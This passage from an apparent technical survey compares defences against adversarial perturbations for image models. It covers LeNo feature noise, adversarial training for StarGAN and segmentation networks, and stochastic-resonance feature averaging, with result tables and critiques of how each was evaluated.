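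Training uses only clean images. The first phase alternates between updating the network and updating the noise weights. In the second phase, the noise and the layers before it stay fixed while the rest of the network learns to estimate the noise.

Nearly all of LeNo's protection comes from the noise. On BBSNet, a detector that also takes a depth map, the noise raised F-beta under PGD from 19.8% to 75.8% on one test set, while clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 85.4%. Adding the estimation step raised clean accuracy to 87.4% and left the attacked score unchanged. LeNo lowered GateNet's clean score by between 0.8 points on ECSSD and 3.1 on the harder DUTS photos. It added 0.2 milliseconds to GateNet's 40, whereas ROSA added about a second.

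When an attack barely works, any loss of accuracy on clean images makes a defence harmful. Wang and colleagues used ROSA's attack to make perturbations against GateNet, then tested them on PFSNet, another detector. PFSNet scored 93.6% with no defence, 92.3% with the LeNo defence and 88.3% with ROSA's defence.

The noise LeNo adds to features doesn't block gradients, so an attacker could run PGD on the defended network without any special technique. But as the paper describes the tests, Wang and colleagues made the attack images on ordinary pretrained models. Retraining gave the defended GateNet different weights, so the 65.4% measures how well it resists perturbations made for its undefended version. The transfer tests on PiCANet showed that a detector can be almost unaffected by perturbations made for another network and still fail badly on perturbations made for it.

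### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model at each step and trains it to handle the altered inputs. This defense doesn't rely on hiding anything, but it requires more computation and lowers accuracy on clean images. Image translation also has no correct output to train the model toward.

Ruiz and colleagues adapted the method to StarGAN, the face editor. In this setting the defended model is the one that misusers run, so a better defence makes photos harder to protect. Their first version perturbs the photo that the generator $G$ receives:

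$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x,c,\eta}[\log(1 - D(G(x + \eta, c)))]$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real, $c$ is the requested edit and $\eta$ is the perturbation. The second version also perturbs the discriminator's input images, both real and generated, so that $D$ too learns to handle perturbed input.

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to predict the true label of an attacked image. Both versions for image translation train the model only to make the edited photo look real, and by themselves they don't require it to match the edit of the clean photo.

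Ruiz and colleagues trained with 10 steps of PGD at a budget of about 13 levels and tested at half that budget, using the same 0.05 threshold to count an image as disrupted. In the rows that include a blur, the attacker knew which blur was used.

| Defence for StarGAN | Disrupted by FGSM | Disrupted by PGD | Average distance, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.981 |
| Blur | 37.6% | 89.2% | 0.133 |
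| Training, generator only | 15.6% | 95.2% | 0.186 |
| Training, generator and discriminator | 17.2% | 87.6% | 0.136 |
| Both networks trained, plus blur | 10.4% | 37.2% | 0.062 |

The training barely reduced the share of images that PGD disrupted, but it did make the disruption smaller. The typical change to an output value fell from about 126 brightness levels to 47 with the second kind of training, and to 32 with blur added, which is still easy to see. The paper gives no figures for how well the hardened StarGAN edits ordinary photos, which are also needed to judge the defence.

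Segmentation has correct labels, so adversarial training is more straightforward there, and researchers have taken it further. Song and colleagues, who designed the EroSeg attack for this purpose, train on both clean and perturbed images. They choose the network's weights to minimise the average, over all training images, of

$$\ell(0) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \ell(\delta)$$

where $\ell(\delta)$ is the loss on an image after adding the perturbation $\delta$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the perturbed copy counts. The maximum is an attack, and a better attack should give better training examples. Song and colleagues compared five, with seven steps each, on DeepLabV3 and PASCAL VOC. RP-PGD, from 2025, concentrates on object regions and boundaries. The last column gives mIoU under 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 8.

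| Attack used in training | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 5.5% |
| PGD | 65.8% | 25.1% |
| SegPGD | 67.9% | 24.6% |
| CosPGD | 66.1% | 25.1% |
| RP-PGD | 69.3% | 26.0% |
| EroSeg | 71.5% | 26.6% |

Robustness differed by only 2 points between the best and worst training attacks. EroSeg's advantage is mostly on clean images, where it lost 5 points and PGD lost 10. With three steps instead of seven, EroSeg lost under 3 points on clean images, but its score under attack dropped to 21.6%. Seven steps require seven extra gradient computations for every batch of perturbed images, so training takes several times as long.

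The scores under attack are probably too high. Song and colleagues tested their hardened models with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but not with SegPGD, CosPGD or any of the stronger methods that target segmentation. EroSeg's objective also mixes clean and perturbed images, and Halmosi and colleagues found that every model trained on an even mix of the two collapsed in their tests.

Adversarial training can still produce real robustness. Croce and colleagues' adversarially trained PASCAL VOC model classified more than a quarter of pixels correctly under their three combined attacks.

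For fixation prediction, Che and colleagues call adversarial training the most efficient defence available, but their transfer attack, SMBEA, still weakens models trained this way. It cut the correlation coefficient (CC) of adversarially trained versions of GazeGAN and SAM-ResNet by 0.33 to 0.35 after seven batches of source models, and by more than 0.2 after three. If the adversarially trained GazeGAN began near the 0.8 that Borji and colleagues measured for the ordinary version, it would have ended near 0.47, still better than a blob at the centre of the image.

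Che and colleagues increased the perturbation budget with each batch. If it started at the same level as in their other saliency tests, it had reached an average of about 21 levels out of 255 by the seventh batch. They don't say what budget they used to train the hardened models, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained on weak perturbations to resist strong ones. They also didn't test unhardened copies of the same two models, so it is unknown how much the training helped.

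### Averaging over small shifts

A test-time defence leaves the model's weights alone and changes only how it runs. Lao and colleagues apply their method of averaging features over shifted copies of the image, which they call stochastic resonance, to several tasks with an output for every pixel. For $N$ copies, the averaged features are

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{g_i}\big(\phi(g_i(x))\big)$$

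Here $g_i$ is a shift, $\phi$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, and $A_{g_i}$ moves the features back. Shifts of up to 1 pixel give 9 copies, and shifts of up to 3 pixels give 49. The photo's own features should agree across copies, but the effects of the perturbation depend on exact pixel positions, so they should partly cancel.

If the effects were unrelated from copy to copy, averaging 49 of them would leave about a seventh of the typical effect. Lao and colleagues measured the correlation in one classifier under an attacker who knew the defence, and found values from 0.09 in the first layer to 0.41 in a deep one. For effects of equal size with correlation $\rho$, the share left after averaging is

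$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

which is about a third for 0.09 and 65% for 0.41. The defence should therefore help much less than perfect cancellation would, and it should do better in early layers. On the classifier ResNet-50, averaging after the second of the network's four main blocks did work better than averaging after the third.

The table gives results on three dense tasks. The limits are on the 0–255 scale.

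| Task and measure | Attack | Limit | No defence | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo depth, average error in pixels | PGD | 1.3 | 64.0 | 18.0 |
| Stereo depth, average error in pixels | PGD | 5.1 | 161.7 | 77.6 |
| Segmentation, mIoU | CosPGD | 4 | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| Segmentation, mIoU | SegPGD | 4 | 0.5% | 9.1% |
| Segmentation, mIoU | SegPGD | 8 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Depth from one image, root-mean-square error | PGD | 8 | 0.645 | 0.564 |

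The defence reduced errors in every row of the table, but the defended models are often still unusable. A stereo error of 78 pixels ruins the depth estimate, and a segmentation mIoU of 2.3% is also too low to be useful. The headline recovery of 68% for depth from one image uses a measure that gives large errors extra weight. By root-mean-square error, the defence recovered 32% of the lost accuracy, and only 7% with a larger network. For optical flow, the best recovery was 29%.

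Randomized smoothing, a simpler method that adds random noise to copies of the input and combines the predictions, sometimes did better than stochastic resonance. On stereo depth with a limit of 1.3, it cut the average error to 11 pixels, compared with 18 for stochastic resonance. It also did better at a smaller limit but worse at the two larger ones.

In the main results, only the small-image classification figures are labelled as coming from an attacker who knew the defence, and in those figures about a third of the defence's gain disappeared. Lao and colleagues argue that such attacks are impractical because the memory needed for one 224×224 image rises from 346 MB to 10.6 GB. But many consumer graphics cards have more memory than that, and an attacker can reduce the amount needed by using a few random shifts at each step. The memory requirement discourages attackers but does not make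 the model itself more robust.

Lao and colleagues didn't test their method on models that output images, so it isn't clear whether it would avoid the damage that JPEG does to translated or restored images. The closest evidence is from Choi and colleagues, who tested self-ensembling. This method also transforms the input, reverses the transformation and averages the results, but it reverses and averages the finished outputs instead of the features. It preserved quality on unattacked images better than any other defence they tested. On optical flow, however, Lao and colleagues found that averaging outputs protected the model less than averaging features.
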